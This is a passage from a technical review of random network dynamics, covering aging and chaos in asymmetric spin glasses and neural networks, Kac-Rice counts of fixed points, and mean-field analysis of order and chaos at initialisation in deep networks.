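The difference comes from the curvature of the energy around a minimum. If the curvature in some direction is $\lambda$, a small extra force $f$ moves the resting point by $f/\lambda$. With $f=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the shift is 0.02, and the system stays in the same minimum. With $\lambda=0.001$, the formula gives a shift of 10, which is far outside the minimum because spins have a typical size of 1. In a marginal state, the smallest curvature goes to zero as $N$ grows, so a force of any fixed strength can push the system out.

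All the low-lying states of the SK model are marginal, but the $p$-spin model also has non-marginal minima well below its threshold energy, and these survive a moderate amount of asymmetry. Cugliandolo and colleagues compare them to the memory states of Hopfield's network, which studies in 1986 and 1987 had already found to be robust.

Unlike an infinite system, a finite one that starts at random can get below the threshold. Cugliandolo and colleagues simulated 50 two-state spins that interact in threes, at $\rho=0.5$ and $T=0.01$. The system stayed in traps for long periods, during which its energy barely changed, then escaped and moved rapidly at high energy until it fell into another trap. An enlarged view of the first 10,000 sweeps looked much like the whole run, and the longest trap lasted for a large part of the run. Systems of 100 or 200 spins took longer both to fall into a trap and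 to escape.

The same small system can thus look frozen or changing depending on when one observes it. Cugliandolo and colleagues point out that this is relevant to biological networks, which are also finite.

Other forms of asymmetry can leave aging intact even in an infinite system. Cugliandolo and colleagues mention a case in which the forces that don't derive from an energy function vary over a different distance in configuration space than the forces that do. The review *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) describes another case, in which two spherical spin glasses each have symmetric internal couplings but influence each other unequally. This pair can age and oscillate at the same time.

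### A trace of aging in the steady state

Near $\rho=1$, the steady state responds to a field much like an aging system. Cugliandolo and colleagues plotted the response to a steady field against the correlation for $\rho=0.3$, 0.7 and 0.9. As $\rho$ increased, the graph smoothly approached the two straight lines of the aging symmetric model. Slow rearrangements can therefore behave as if hotter than fast ones even after the system has stopped aging.

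The spherical model with pair interactions shows that asymmetry can violate the fluctuation-dissipation theorem without producing a second temperature. For independent couplings, Garcés and Levis find that the ratio of the response to the value the theorem predicts is

$$X(t)=e^{-(\sqrt{1+T^2}-T)\,t}.$$

The ratio starts at 1 and falls steadily to zero, with a time constant of about 1.6 at $T=0.5$. No single effective temperature describes the slow part. With fully antisymmetric couplings ($\rho=-1$), the correlation and the response are the same function, an oscillation that decays over a time of order $1/T$.

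### Simulations of the SK model

The curvature argument suggests that the SK model should lose its glassy behavior at any $\rho<1$. Iori and Marinari tested this with 1,024 two-state spins at $T=0.2$. They mixed symmetric couplings with a fraction $\epsilon$ of independent ones, which corresponds to

$$\rho=\frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{(1-\epsilon)^2+\epsilon^2}.$$

At $\epsilon=0.4$ ($\rho\approx0.69$) aging stopped early, and the correlation curves hardly changed once the system was about 32 steps old. But at $\epsilon=0.1$ ($\rho\approx0.99$) the system aged almost exactly like the symmetric model throughout the simulation, about 16,000 steps, and its energy approached its final value by the same power law. The only detectable difference was that the correlation decayed slightly faster at the longest times.

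This could be interrupted aging that had not yet stopped. Iori and Marinari doubted that explanation because of the intermediate case, $\epsilon=0.2$ ($\rho\approx0.94$). They estimated its correlation time at 300 steps or more, so a much younger system should still have aged normally, but its curves differed from those of the symmetric model even at an age of two to four steps. As $\epsilon$ decreased, the correlation time also grew faster than the $\epsilon^{-6}$ of the spherical model. They could not exclude a critical asymmetry below which glassy behavior survives.

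At $T=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.3$, the distribution of the overlap between two copies had two peaks with 64 spins, as in a spin glass, but a single broad peak around zero with 256 spins. At $\epsilon=0.1$ it had two peaks at every size they could bring to a steady state, but these might also vanish in larger systems.

### Chaos close to the symmetric limit

The thermal noise in these models makes it hard to tell whether the motion in the steady state is chaotic. Fournier and Urbani (2026), in *Chaos in high-dimensional dynamical systems with tunable non-reciprocity*, therefore studied a system without noise:

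$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=-\mu(t)\,x_i+g\big[\sqrt{1-\rho}\;r_i(x)+\sqrt{\rho}\;s_i(x)\big].$$

Both $r$ and $s$ are random forces, but only $s$ comes from an energy function. The coefficient $\mu$ grows with the mean squared activity and keeps the activities from diverging. In one version of the model the forces are quadratic in the activities, and in the other they also have a linear part. As in the spherical $p$-spin model, the mean-field equations contain only $C$ and $R$, so Fournier and Urbani could solve them numerically for an infinite system.

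They first asked whether the system comes to rest. The mean squared speed, $\Phi=\frac1N\sum_i(dx_i/dt)^2$, would go to zero if it did. (They call $\Phi$ the squared force, because the right-hand side of the equation is the total force on a unit.) At every $\rho<1$ they studied, $\Phi$ levelled off at a positive value. Close to $\rho=1$ it followed

$$\Phi(t)\approx(1-\rho)^{5/2}\,w\big(t\,(1-\rho)^{3/2}\big),$$

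where the function $w$ becomes constant at large arguments. Going from $\rho=0.9$ to $\rho=0.99$ makes the final $\Phi$ about 300 times smaller and the time needed to reach it about 30 times longer.

Before the asymmetry affects the dynamics, $\Phi$ cannot depend on $\rho$. The powers of $1-\rho$ cancel only if $w$ falls as the $-5/3$ power of its argument, so $\Phi$ falls as $t^{-5/3}$ in this early stage. The system slows down as if it were symmetric until it is so slow that the asymmetric forces dominate, and these then keep it moving at a constant average speed.

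In *Non-reciprocal interactions and high-dimensional chaos*, Fournier, Pacco and colleagues (2025) had found the same time scale, $(1-\rho)^{-3/2}$, in a version of the model on a sphere. There the restoring force stops short of the value for marginal states by an amount proportional to $1-\rho$, so an infinite system gets close to the marginal states but never settles in them.

These exponents are compatible with those of 1987 because they measure something different. The 1987 work used a parameter $k$ with $\rho=(1-k^2)/(1+k^2)$, so $1-\rho\approx2k^2$ when $k$ is small. Its correlation time of order $k^{-6}$ is therefore of order $(1-\rho)^{-3}$, whereas $(1-\rho)^{-3/2}$ corresponds to $k^{-3}$. The older exponent describes how long correlations last in the steady state of a noisy spherical model with pair interactions, while the newer one describes how long a noiseless nonlinear system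 takes to reach its steady state.

Fournier and Urbani tested for chaos with the two-copy method. The equation for the squared distance between the copies has a memory term proportional to $\rho$, as does the equation for one copy. The maximal Lyapunov exponent was positive at every $\rho<1$ they studied.

At fixed $g$, the exponent first rises with $\rho$ and then falls to zero as $\rho$ approaches 1. In the version with linear forces, the shifting threshold may explain why adding forces from an energy function can make the system more chaotic. More symmetry lowers the gain at which activity begins, so a system with fixed $g$ is further above the onset, which strengthens chaos. Closer to $\rho=1$, the slowing has the larger effect. When Fournier and Urbani raised $\rho$ and kept $g$ at a constant distance above the threshold, the exponent only fell. The version with purely quadratic forces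 shows the same rise and fall, but the linear threshold cannot explain it there.

Fournier and Urbani solved the mean-field equations only for these two versions of their own model. For the SCS model they ran simulations at $g=1.5$, with up to 10,000 neurons. The exponent again rose and then fell, and the approach to the steady state fitted the same two powers, though the finite size of the network affected the results at large $\rho$. An infinite SCS network is therefore probably chaotic up to $\rho=1$, but no one has yet derived this from the network's own equations.

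Sherf and colleagues provide independent support from simulations of 2,000 tanh neurons. With $g(1+\rho)$ held at 1.4, the Lyapunov exponent and the dimension of the activity both fell as $\rho$ rose from about −0.7 towards 1. Both also fell as $\rho$ decreased below −0.7. Keeping the product constant requires raising $g$ from 1.4 at $\rho=0$ to 14 at $\rho=-0.9$. At such a high gain, most neurons are saturated and hardly respond to small disturbances.

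### Neurons that feed back on themselves

In their simulations of chaotic networks, Martí and colleagues found that symmetry does more than slow the fluctuations. As $\rho$ increases, neurons spend more of their time close to their highest or lowest activity. *Topological Origin of the Diversity of Timescales in Recurrent Neural Circuits* explains this with a simplified memory term. The response $R$ decays much faster than the correlation, so one can treat the feedback as immediate:

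$$\frac{dh}{dt}\approx-h+\rho\chi\,\phi(gh)+\eta(t).$$

The neuron now acts as if it had a connection to itself. If $\rho\chi g>1$, this connection is strong enough to create two preferred potentials, one positive and one negative. The neuron stays near one of them until input from the rest of the network pushes it to the other, which can take much longer than the neuron's own time constant. The approximation gets the mechanism right but underestimates the time scales, because part of the slowing comes from the time the feedback takes to return.

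In a network where some neurons have many more connections than others, the strength of this self-connection and the variance of the input that makes the neuron switch are both proportional to the number of connections. But the barrier between the two preferred potentials grows faster than the variance, so highly connected neurons switch less often. This effect is absent without symmetry. In a numerical solution with $\rho=0$, neurons with 100 and with 1,000 connections had essentially the same correlation time, and the times differed only when $\rho$ increased. Recordings from the mouse cortex are consistent with this effect, since neurons with more incoming connections tend to have slower activity. A model with the measured wiring produces a similarly broad range of time scales.

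The same work found a regime that seems inconsistent with chaos occurring at every $\rho<1$. At $g=3$, in networks with very uneven numbers of connections, the Lyapunov exponent became slightly negative at large $\rho$. Above $\rho\approx0.6$, two copies of the network started from different states also kept different average activities, so the network no longer explored all its states.

The finite size of these networks could account for the difference, because a small network can settle at stable fixed points that an infinite one would not reach. Sherf and colleagues measured how often this happens in networks of 700 neurons with $g(1+\rho)=1.2$. Of 3,000 networks with symmetric couplings, 2,960 came to rest in the time allowed, as did 740 of 3,000 with independent couplings, although an infinite network of that kind is chaotic. The distance a network travelled through state space before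 coming to rest grew with the number of neurons, but more slowly at larger $\rho$. A strongly symmetric network may therefore have to be much larger than an asymmetric one before its chaos becomes visible in a simulation.

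## Counting fixed points to explain chaos, from 2013

In the spherical $p$-spin model, the change from saddles to minima at the threshold energy helps explain where the dynamics stalls. A random neural network has no energy function, but in 2013 Gilles Wainrib and Jonathan Touboul proposed that its fixed points might explain chaos in a similar way.

Above the onset of chaos, most fixed points of the SCS network are saddles, which attract in some directions and repel in others. A trajectory might approach one saddle along its attracting directions, leave along a repelling direction, and then move towards another saddle. Two almost identical trajectories could then leave the same saddle in different directions. To test this picture, theorists had to find out how many fixed points a network has, how stable they are, and whether trajectories come near them.

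### The Kac-Rice formula

Start with a smooth function $f(x)$ of one variable and count its zeros. The delta function $\delta(f(x))$ is zero except where $f$ vanishes. Think of it as a narrow box of height $1/2a$ that covers the points where $|f|<a$. Near a zero $x^*$, $f(x)\approx f'(x^*)(x-x^*)$, so the box has width $2a/|f'(x^*)|$ and area $1/|f'(x^*)|$. Multiplying by the slope makes every zero contribute exactly one:

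$$\text{number of zeros}=\int dx\;\delta(f(x))\,|f'(x)| .$$

The function $x^3-x$, for example, has zeros at −1, 0 and 1, with slopes 2, −1 and 2. The integral is 3, the number of zeros, but it would be ½ + 1 + ½ = 2 without the slope factor.

For a random function, one can average the integrand at each point before integrating. Take $f=a\cos x+b\sin x$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent Gaussian numbers of variance one. At every $x$, $f$ and $f'$ are also independent Gaussians of variance one. The probability density of $f$ at zero is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and the average of $|f'|$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the average density of zeros is $1/\pi$. This gives two zeros over a full period of $2\pi$, the correct number for a shifted sine wave.

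In terms of $x_i=gh_i$, the fixed points of the SCS network are the states where all $N$ functions

$$F_i(x)=-x_i+g\sum_jJ_{ij}\tanh x_j$$

vanish together. The slope becomes the determinant of the matrix $F'$ of partial derivatives $\partial F_i/\partial x_j$, which is the factor by which $F$ stretches a small volume:

$$\mathcal N=\int d^Nx\;\delta(F(x))\,|\det F'(x)| .$$

This is the Kac-Rice formula. The determinant is the hard part, because it depends on the same couplings that decide whether $F$ vanishes.

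### Average and typical counts

The number of fixed points usually grows like $e^{N\Sigma}$, where $N$ is the number of neurons and $\Sigma$ is the complexity. A few exceptional networks can dominate the average count, just as rare samples can dominate the average partition function of a spin glass. Suppose a fraction $e^{-0.1N}$ of networks have $e^{0.5N}$ fixed points and all the others have $e^{0.2N}$. With 100 neurons, only about one network in 22,000 is exceptional, but they raise the average from $e^{20}$ to about $e^{40}$. The average can never grow more slowly than the typical count. *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025) notes that the two often differ when an external field or something similar creates a preferred direction.

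The typical count requires the average of $\log\mathcal N$, and this brings replicas back, through the same identity that gives the average of $\log Z$ in a spin glass. For a whole number $n$, $\mathcal N^n$ counts the ways to choose $n$ fixed points of one network:

$$\overline{\mathcal N^n}=\int\prod_{a=1}^nd^Nx^a\;\overline{\prod_{a=1}^n\delta(F(x^a))\,|\det F'(x^a)|} .$$

As with spins, one must then guess the pattern of overlaps between the $n$ states. Most calculations assume that all pairs have the same overlap, because even this case is difficult. The average count needs only $n=1$ and no replicas.

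### A match with the Lyapunov exponent

Wainrib and Touboul (2012), in *Topological and Dynamical Complexity of Random Neural Networks*, calculated the mean number of fixed points in the SCS model. For $g=1+\varepsilon$ with small $\varepsilon$, they showed that every fixed point lies close to the silent state, where the slope of tanh is close to 1. They therefore replaced the determinant by its value at the silent state, $|\det(-I+gJ)|$, and used its average as the mean number of fixed points.

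The eigenvalues of $gJ$ evenly fill a disc of radius $g$. The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of $\log|z-1|$ over these eigenvalues $z$, which gives

$$\Sigma=\ln g+\frac12\Big(\frac1{g^2}-1\Big)\approx\varepsilon^2 .$$

Just above the onset, the squared distance between two copies of the network also grows at the rate $2\lambda\approx\varepsilon^2$, where $\lambda$ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent. Wainrib and Touboul noticed that both rates grow like $\ln g$ at high gain, although their approximation does not apply there. They conjectured a deep link between the number of fixed points and the strength of chaos.

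As a further test, they simulated a particle moving in a plane over randomly placed hills, each of which creates an unstable fixed point. The Lyapunov exponent, averaged over 100 landscapes, rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of fixed points.

### A cubic law instead of a quadratic one

Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2023), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, calculated the same average without assuming that the gain is close to 1. They kept the dependence of the determinant on the state $x$ and found

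$$\Sigma\approx\Big(\frac23\Big)^4\varepsilon^3\approx0.20\,\varepsilon^3 .$$

For 1,000 neurons at $g=1.1$, the quadratic law gives about $e^{10}\approx22{,}000$ fixed points. The cubic law gives about $e^{0.2}\approx1.2$, so the network would have hardly any fixed points besides the silent state. The results conflict because both are meant to give the average number of fixed points in the same model.

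A linear network shows what is wrong with the quadratic law. Replacing tanh with a straight line gives the equation $x=gJx$, whose only solution is $x=0$, except for special values of the couplings. The Kac-Rice formula gives the correct count of one, because the delta function contributes a factor of $1/|\det(-I+gJ)|$, which cancels the determinant. Wainrib and Touboul's approximation leaves out this cancellation, so it would give exponentially many fixed points for a linear network.

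In the nonlinear network the cancellation is nearly complete. For states whose mean squared size, $q=\frac1N\sum_ix_i^2$, is below $\varepsilon$, saturation lowers the effective gain to about $1+\varepsilon-q$, so the determinant contributes a factor of about $e^{N(\varepsilon-q)^2}$. The probability that $F$ vanishes contributes about $e^{-N(\varepsilon-q)^2}$, leaving only terms of order $\varepsilon^3$.

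Stubenrauch and colleagues also searched for fixed points in networks of 100 neurons, and the numbers they found agree with their formula and not with the earlier one. At high gain, the complexity they calculate levels off at about 0.26, whereas the Lyapunov exponent keeps growing. Chaos and many fixed points still both appear at $g=1$, but the complexity and the Lyapunov exponent grow at different rates at both ends of the range.

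The same problem affects a more recent result for partly symmetric couplings. Sherf and colleagues replaced the determinant by its value at silence and obtained

$$\Sigma=\frac1{2g^2(1+\rho)}-\frac12+\ln g .$$

At the threshold $g(1+\rho)=1$, this formula gives 0.44 for $\rho=-0.5$ and −0.16 for $\rho=0.5$. A negative value is impossible because silence is always a fixed point, and Sherf and colleagues acknowledge that the formula does not describe networks with $\rho>0$. But the cancellation is also missing for $\rho<0$, so their conclusion that antisymmetry greatly increases the number of fixed points needs a new calculation. The calculated complexity also keeps rising as $\rho$ falls below about −0.7, where the Lyapunov exponent in their simulations drops.

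### Fixed points as distant landmarks

The Kac-Rice integrand also gives the location of the fixed points. Stubenrauch and colleagues found that in a large network, nearly all fixed points lie on a thin shell, at the same distance from the origin. The trajectory moves on another thin shell, which is farther out at every gain above the onset.

Near $g=1$, the mean squared size is about $\frac23\varepsilon$ for typical fixed points and $\varepsilon$ for the trajectory, so the fixed points are about 18% closer to the origin. The constant solution of the mean-field equation also has a variance of about $\varepsilon$, so it does not describe the typical fixed points.

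This gap seems to rule out the idea that trajectories wander from saddle to saddle. To check, Stubenrauch and colleagues took a network of 100 neurons at $g=5$, found a large share of its fixed points, and tracked which one was nearest to the network's state as it evolved. They predicted the state's velocity from the equations linearised around that fixed point. The correlation between predicted and actual velocity was about 0.5.

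Moving a reference point directly towards or away from the origin hardly affects such a prediction, but rotating it about the origin quickly ruins the prediction. The distance between the shells therefore matters less than the angle between the trajectory and the fixed point. The trajectory also passed closer to fixed points than random states with the same statistics did, probably because a fixed point attracts in most directions, so almost every state on a small sphere around it at first moves inward. The prediction was better while the network approached a fixed point than while it moved away.

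The journal version, *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks* (Stubenrauch, Keup and Kurth, 2025), adds that the directions in which the fixed points vary most align with those in which the activity varies most. Fixed points therefore seem to influence the trajectory, though from some distance. The strength of this influence is hard to test in much larger networks, because no one can list their fixed points.

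Having many fixed points is also not enough to make a network chaotic. Stubenrauch and colleagues gave each neuron its own constant random input. When the inputs were strong, the network had exponentially many fixed points across a range of gains where it was not chaotic.

### A model with an exact comparison

Fournier and colleagues chose a model in which they could calculate both the dynamics and the typical number of fixed points for an infinite system. For independent couplings it is

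$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=-\lambda x_i+r_i(x)+Jm,\qquad \lambda=\frac1N\sum_jx_j^2-\gamma,\qquad m=\frac1N\sum_jx_j .$$

The random force $r_i$ is quadratic in the activities and has strength $g$. Its values at two states $x$ and $y$ have covariance $2g^2(x\cdot y/N)^2$. The coefficient $\lambda$ grows with activity, as in the model of Fournier and Urbani, but is negative when activity is weak, so activity does not die out. Here $J$ is a single positive number that sets how strongly every unit is pushed towards the average activity $m$, the magnetisation.

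The one-unit equation is linear:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\lambda x+Jm+\eta(t),\qquad\langle\eta(t)\eta(t')\rangle=2g^2C(t,t')^2 .$$

Averaging it gives $dm/dt=(J-\lambda)m$. A steady state with $m\neq0$ therefore needs $\lambda=J$, and the mean squared activity is $C_0=J+\gamma$.

As in the SCS model, the correlation moves like a particle in a potential, which here is a cubic. The particle starts at rest at $C_0$ and comes to rest on a hilltop at

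$$C_\infty=\frac12\Big(\frac{3\lambda^2}{4g^2}-C_0\Big).$$

At a fixed point $C_\infty=C_0$, and in chaos without magnetisation $C_\infty=0$. Setting $\lambda=J$ and $C_\infty$ equal to each of these values gives the two dynamical transitions:

$$J_{\rm mag}=\frac23g\Big(g+\sqrt{3\gamma+g^2}\Big),\qquad J_{\rm rest}=2g\Big(g+\sqrt{\gamma+g^2}\Big).$$

The replica calculation gives a third value, above which there are exponentially many fixed points with $m>0$:

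$$J_\Sigma=\Big(\sqrt{\ln16}-\sqrt{\ln16-2}\Big)\,g\,\Big(\sqrt{\gamma+g^2\ln2}+g\sqrt{\ln2}\Big).$$

For $g=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the three values are $J_\Sigma\approx1.51$, $J_{\rm mag}\approx1.72$ and $J_{\rm rest}\approx4.45$:

| Range of $J$ | Exponentially many fixed points with $m>0$? | Long-time dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.51 | No | Chaos with $m=0$ |
| 1.51 to 1.72 | Yes | Chaos with $m=0$ |
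| 1.72 to about 4.45 | Yes, over most of the range | Chaos with $m>0$ |
| Above 4.45 | No, only a stable one that attracts the dynamics | Rest at that fixed point, $m>0$ |

The dynamics become magnetised at 1.72, rather than at 1.51 as the fixed points alone would suggest. The other transition can be predicted from the fixed points, because the fixed point where the system rests loses its stability at exactly $J_{\rm rest}$. Exponentially many unstable fixed points with $m=0$ exist even above 4.45, where there is no chaos.

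The typical number of fixed points with $m=0$ and mean squared activity $q$ follows from

$$\Sigma(q)=\frac12\ln2-\frac{(q-\gamma)^2}{8g^2q} .$$

The complexity peaks at about 0.35, when $q=\gamma=0.5$. The chaotic dynamics with $m=0$ has $C_0\approx2.22$, and the complexity at that value is only 0.18. So exponentially many fixed points lie at the same distance from the origin as the trajectory, but in a network of 100 units they make up only about one in 17 million fixed points.

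All of these fixed points are unstable. The eigenvalues of the linearised equations fill a disc centred at $\gamma-q$ with radius $2g\sqrt q$, so stability requires $q\geq4.95$, but the complexity is already zero at $q\approx3.71$. For magnetised chaos, the comparison fails in another way, because fixed points at the trajectory's distance typically have a different magnetisation.

### Why the residual force matters

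Near a fixed point the mean squared force would be close to zero. In the chaotic state with $m=0$ it is instead

$$\frac1N\sum_i\Big(\frac{dx_i}{dt}\Big)^2=\frac23g^2C_0^2\approx3.29 .$$

A unit's typical speed is therefore about 1.8, while its typical activity is about 1.5. If the system kept its velocity for one unit of time, it would move farther than its distance from the origin.

In an infinite system, this average over units is the same at every moment, so it cannot hide slow periods between fast ones, as a long-time average could. The system therefore never slows down near a fixed point. Fournier and colleagues conclude that lingering near unstable fixed points cannot explain the chaos.

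Their result does not contradict the correlation of 0.5 in the SCS network. A fixed point can partly predict the direction of motion at a distance, even if the trajectory never comes close enough to slow down. The two groups also used different models, and one studied an infinite system while the other used 100 neurons.

The spin-glass explanation still fails when the forces are more symmetric. Exponentially many stable fixed points with $m=0$ appear when $\rho$ exceeds $(1-\ln2)/(2\ln2-1)\approx0.79$, but an infinite system started at random does not settle at them for any of the values of $\rho<1$ that Fournier and colleagues studied.

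### An attractor among the saddles

Yang, La Camera and Mongillo (2025), in *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks*, found a closer connection in a model meant to resemble a small piece of cortex:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=-x_i+\sqrt N+\frac1{\sqrt N}\sum_jw_{ij}\,\phi(x_j),\qquad \phi(x)=\max(0,x) .$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ are independent, with mean −1 and variance $\sigma^2$. An external input of $\sqrt N$ excites every neuron, and the network's average inhibition nearly cancels it, leaving a net input of order one.

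This threshold-linear response greatly simplifies the determinant because its slope is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for a silent one. If a fraction $f$ of the neurons is active, $fN$ eigenvalues fill a disc of radius $\sigma\sqrt f$ around −1, and almost all the others equal −1. At the onset of chaos half the neurons are active, so the disc reaches zero at $\sigma=\sqrt2$. Yang and colleagues assumed that the eigenvalues have the same distribution at a fixed point as at an unrelated state, and that all pairs of fixed points with the same $f$ have the same overlap.

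The network has one stable fixed point below $\sigma=\sqrt2$ and exponentially many fixed points above it, all of them saddles. The average count exceeds the typical count, but only slightly in the range examined. The fixed points found by searching networks of up to 200 neurons agreed fairly well with the predicted numbers and stability.

At $\sigma=2.5$, fewer than 4% of the directions at a typical fixed point are unstable. In the model of Fournier and colleagues, the disc for the most numerous fixed points is centred at zero, so half of the directions are unstable. The results differ because a threshold-linear neuron always has a leak of strength 1, whereas $\lambda$ is zero at the most numerous fixed points of the other model.

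The fixed points of one network are also strongly correlated, even though the weights are independent. Each neuron receives its input through the same weights at every fixed point, so its activity tends to be similar across them. The fixed points therefore occupy a much smaller region than random states with the same average and variance would.

Yang and colleagues found that the chaotic attractor lies inside this region. At the same distance from the origin, two states far apart in time on one trajectory overlap more than two fixed points do. This is compatible with the separate shells of Stubenrauch and colleagues because the region includes rare fixed points at many distances, while the shell of fixed points contains only the typical ones. The attractor lies farther from the origin than the typical fixed points in all three models.

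The stability of the fixed points may limit the strength of chaos, although the attractor's location does not determine it. In the networks Yang and colleagues simulated, the fraction of positive Lyapunov exponents stayed below the fraction of unstable directions at states along the trajectory, which was below the fraction at typical fixed points. In their model, where few directions are unstable, this helps to explain why the attractor's dimension is less than 4% of the number of neurons for $\sigma$ up to 4. A similar limit in the model of Fournier and colleagues would allow up to half of the exponents to be positive.

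## Deep networks and networks that learn, from 2015

In models of random recurrent networks, activity evolves over time while the couplings stay fixed. In the deep networks of machine learning, activity passes once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights, and training changes the weights to reduce errors on a set of examples. Before training, the mean-field calculation is simpler than for a recurrent network. During training, the examples serve as the frozen disorder, and the memory term of spin-glass theory reappears in the equations.

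### Depth in place of time

In a deep network with $N$ neurons per layer, the input to neuron $i$ in layer $l+1$ is

$$h_i^{l+1}=\sum_{j=1}^NW_{ij}^{l+1}\phi(h_j^l)+b_i^{l+1}.$$

At initialisation, the start of training, the weights $W_{ij}$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, and the biases $b_i$ have variance $\sigma_b^2$. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, treated the layer number as time. If $q^l$ is the mean square of the inputs in layer $l$, the central limit theorem gives

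$$q^{l+1}=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E_z\,\phi(\sqrt{q^l}\,z)^2+\sigma_b^2 .$$

Two different inputs to the network produce two patterns of activity with a correlation $c^l$. Once $q$ has settled, the correlation obeys

$$c^{l+1}=\frac1q\Big[\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\,\phi(\sqrt q\,z_1)\,\phi\big(\sqrt q\,(c^lz_1+\sqrt{1-(c^l)^2}\,z_2)\big)+\sigma_b^2\Big],$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard Gaussian variables. In networks of 1,000 tanh neurons per layer, $q$ settled within about 4 layers and $c$ within about 20, as the equations predict.

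Identical inputs stay identical, so $c=1$ is always a fixed point. Near it, each layer multiplies the squared distance between the two patterns by

$$\chi_1=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E_z\,\phi'(\sqrt q\,z)^2 .$$

If $\chi_1<1$, similar inputs become indistinguishable with depth, and the network is in its ordered phase. If $\chi_1>1$, they move apart, and the network is chaotic. This is the two-copy test for recurrent networks, with two inputs instead of two starting states. Poole and colleagues call this chaos transient because the network has a last layer. They showed that in the chaotic phase a simple curve of inputs, such as a circle, becomes exponentially more curved with depth.

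The equations for an untrained deep network contain no memory term, because activity never passes through the same weights twice. In a recurrent network, the same coupling matrix acts at every moment, so a neuron's activity can return to it through other neurons. Each layer's weights in an untrained deep network are also independent of all activity in the layers below, so the independence that Amari had to assume for recurrent networks holds by construction. With Gaussian weights, the inputs to each layer are exactly Gaussian given the activity of the previous layer, even in a narrow network.

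### The boundary for tanh

The condition $\chi_1=1$ and the fixed-point equation for $q$ together give the boundary between order and chaos. For tanh, the point of the boundary with activity $q$ is

$$\sigma_w^2=\frac1{\mathbb E_z\,\mathrm{sech}^4(\sqrt q\,z)},\qquad \sigma_b^2=q-\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E_z\tanh^2(\sqrt q\,z).$$

Evaluating the averages numerically gives:

| Activity $q$ | Weight variance $\sigma_w^2$ | Bias variance $\sigma_b^2$ |
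|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.008 |
| 0.57 | 1.76 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.15 |

The condition $\chi_1=1$ is again the de Almeida-Thouless condition for the SK model, with $\sigma_w$ as the inverse temperature and the biases as a random magnetic field of variance $\sigma_b^2/\sigma_w^2$.

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, connected the boundary with the depth at which networks can be trained. In the ordered phase, the difference between two inputs decays with layer number $l$ like $e^{-l/\xi}$, where $\xi=-1/\ln\chi_1$. They trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on standard sets of small images and found that training succeeded if the depth was below about $6\xi$, whatever the data set or training method. They had no explanation for the factor of 6. At a bias variance of 0.05, a weight variance of 1 gives $\chi_1\approx0.76$ and a limit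 of about 22 layers, while a weight variance of 1.66, just below the boundary, gives a limit of about 270.

Training gradients travel backwards through the same layers. On average, each layer multiplies their squared size by $\chi_1$, so they vanish in the ordered phase and explode in the chaotic one. To derive this, Schoenholz and colleagues assumed that the backward pass uses fresh random weights, although it actually reuses the weights of the forward pass. Measurements in networks of 240 layers agreed well with the result.

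Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, removes the sharp boundary. Two passes of the same input with different neurons switched off no longer produce the same activity, so $c=1$ is not a fixed point. Switching off 1% of the neurons limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

### Revisions for real networks

Practitioners now commonly initialise networks at the boundary. For the ReLU response, $\phi(x)=\max(0,x)$, half of the neurons are active on average and have slope 1, so $\chi_1=\sigma_w^2/2$ and the critical weight variance is 2. *Dropout Universality* (2026) notes that He initialisation, a common rule for choosing starting weights, uses this value.

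The choice is more complicated in transformers, the networks behind language models, because their attention layers tend to make the representations of different pieces of text more alike. According to *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025), chaotic tanh layers can offset this at any depth, but they also make gradients explode and training unstable. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) derives the clustering from the random initial weights, whereas earlier stochastic theories added noise from outside.

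Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, revised the boundary for networks of finite width, where the factor that multiplies the squared distance varies from layer to layer. If this factor is 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, the average squared distance over many networks stays constant. But a typical network has equal numbers of both factors, so its squared distance is multiplied by $1.2\times0.8=0.96$ for every two layers and falls to about 14% of its starting value after 96 layers. A few exceptional networks keep the average from falling, much as rare samples dominate the average partition function of a spin glass.

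For a typical distance to stay constant, $\chi_1$ must therefore be slightly above 1. At a bias variance of 0.05, the boundary for tanh moves up by about $8/N$ in weight variance. For $N = 64$ neurons per layer, the formula gives a shift of 0.12 and simulations give 0.14. Keeping the average distance constant instead requires a weight variance slightly below the infinite-width boundary. According to Caesar, this difference explains why simulations of single networks had found a shift while calculations of averages had not.

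The shift also applies to gradients. Caesar showed that if the error at the output points in a random direction, the squared gradient has exactly the same distribution as the squared distance between two nearby inputs, so fresh backward weights are not needed in that case. In networks 64 neurons wide, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 8% of its starting value on the old boundary and 83% on the corrected one.

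An older objection concerns the idea of signal propagation itself. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) complains that the literature never defines the term, and simply treats it as the preservation of correlations between inputs. Caesar used a more concrete measure: how accurately the similarity of two outputs reveals the similarity of the inputs. This information decreases with depth even on the boundary if $q$ is too large. There, the difference $\varepsilon=1-c$ between two inputs obeys

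$$\varepsilon_{l+1}\approx\varepsilon_l-\kappa\varepsilon_l^2,\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \varepsilon_l\approx\frac{\varepsilon_0}{1+\kappa\varepsilon_0l},$$

where $\kappa$ grows with $q$. Large differences shrink and small ones survive, so different pairs end up looking alike. For $\kappa l=2$, differences of 1 and 0.001 become 0.33 and 0.001, and their ratio falls from 1,000 to about 330. The measured information starts to fall at about this point. Deeper networks therefore need weaker activity, with $q\approx0.31$ for 32 layers and 0.14 for 96.

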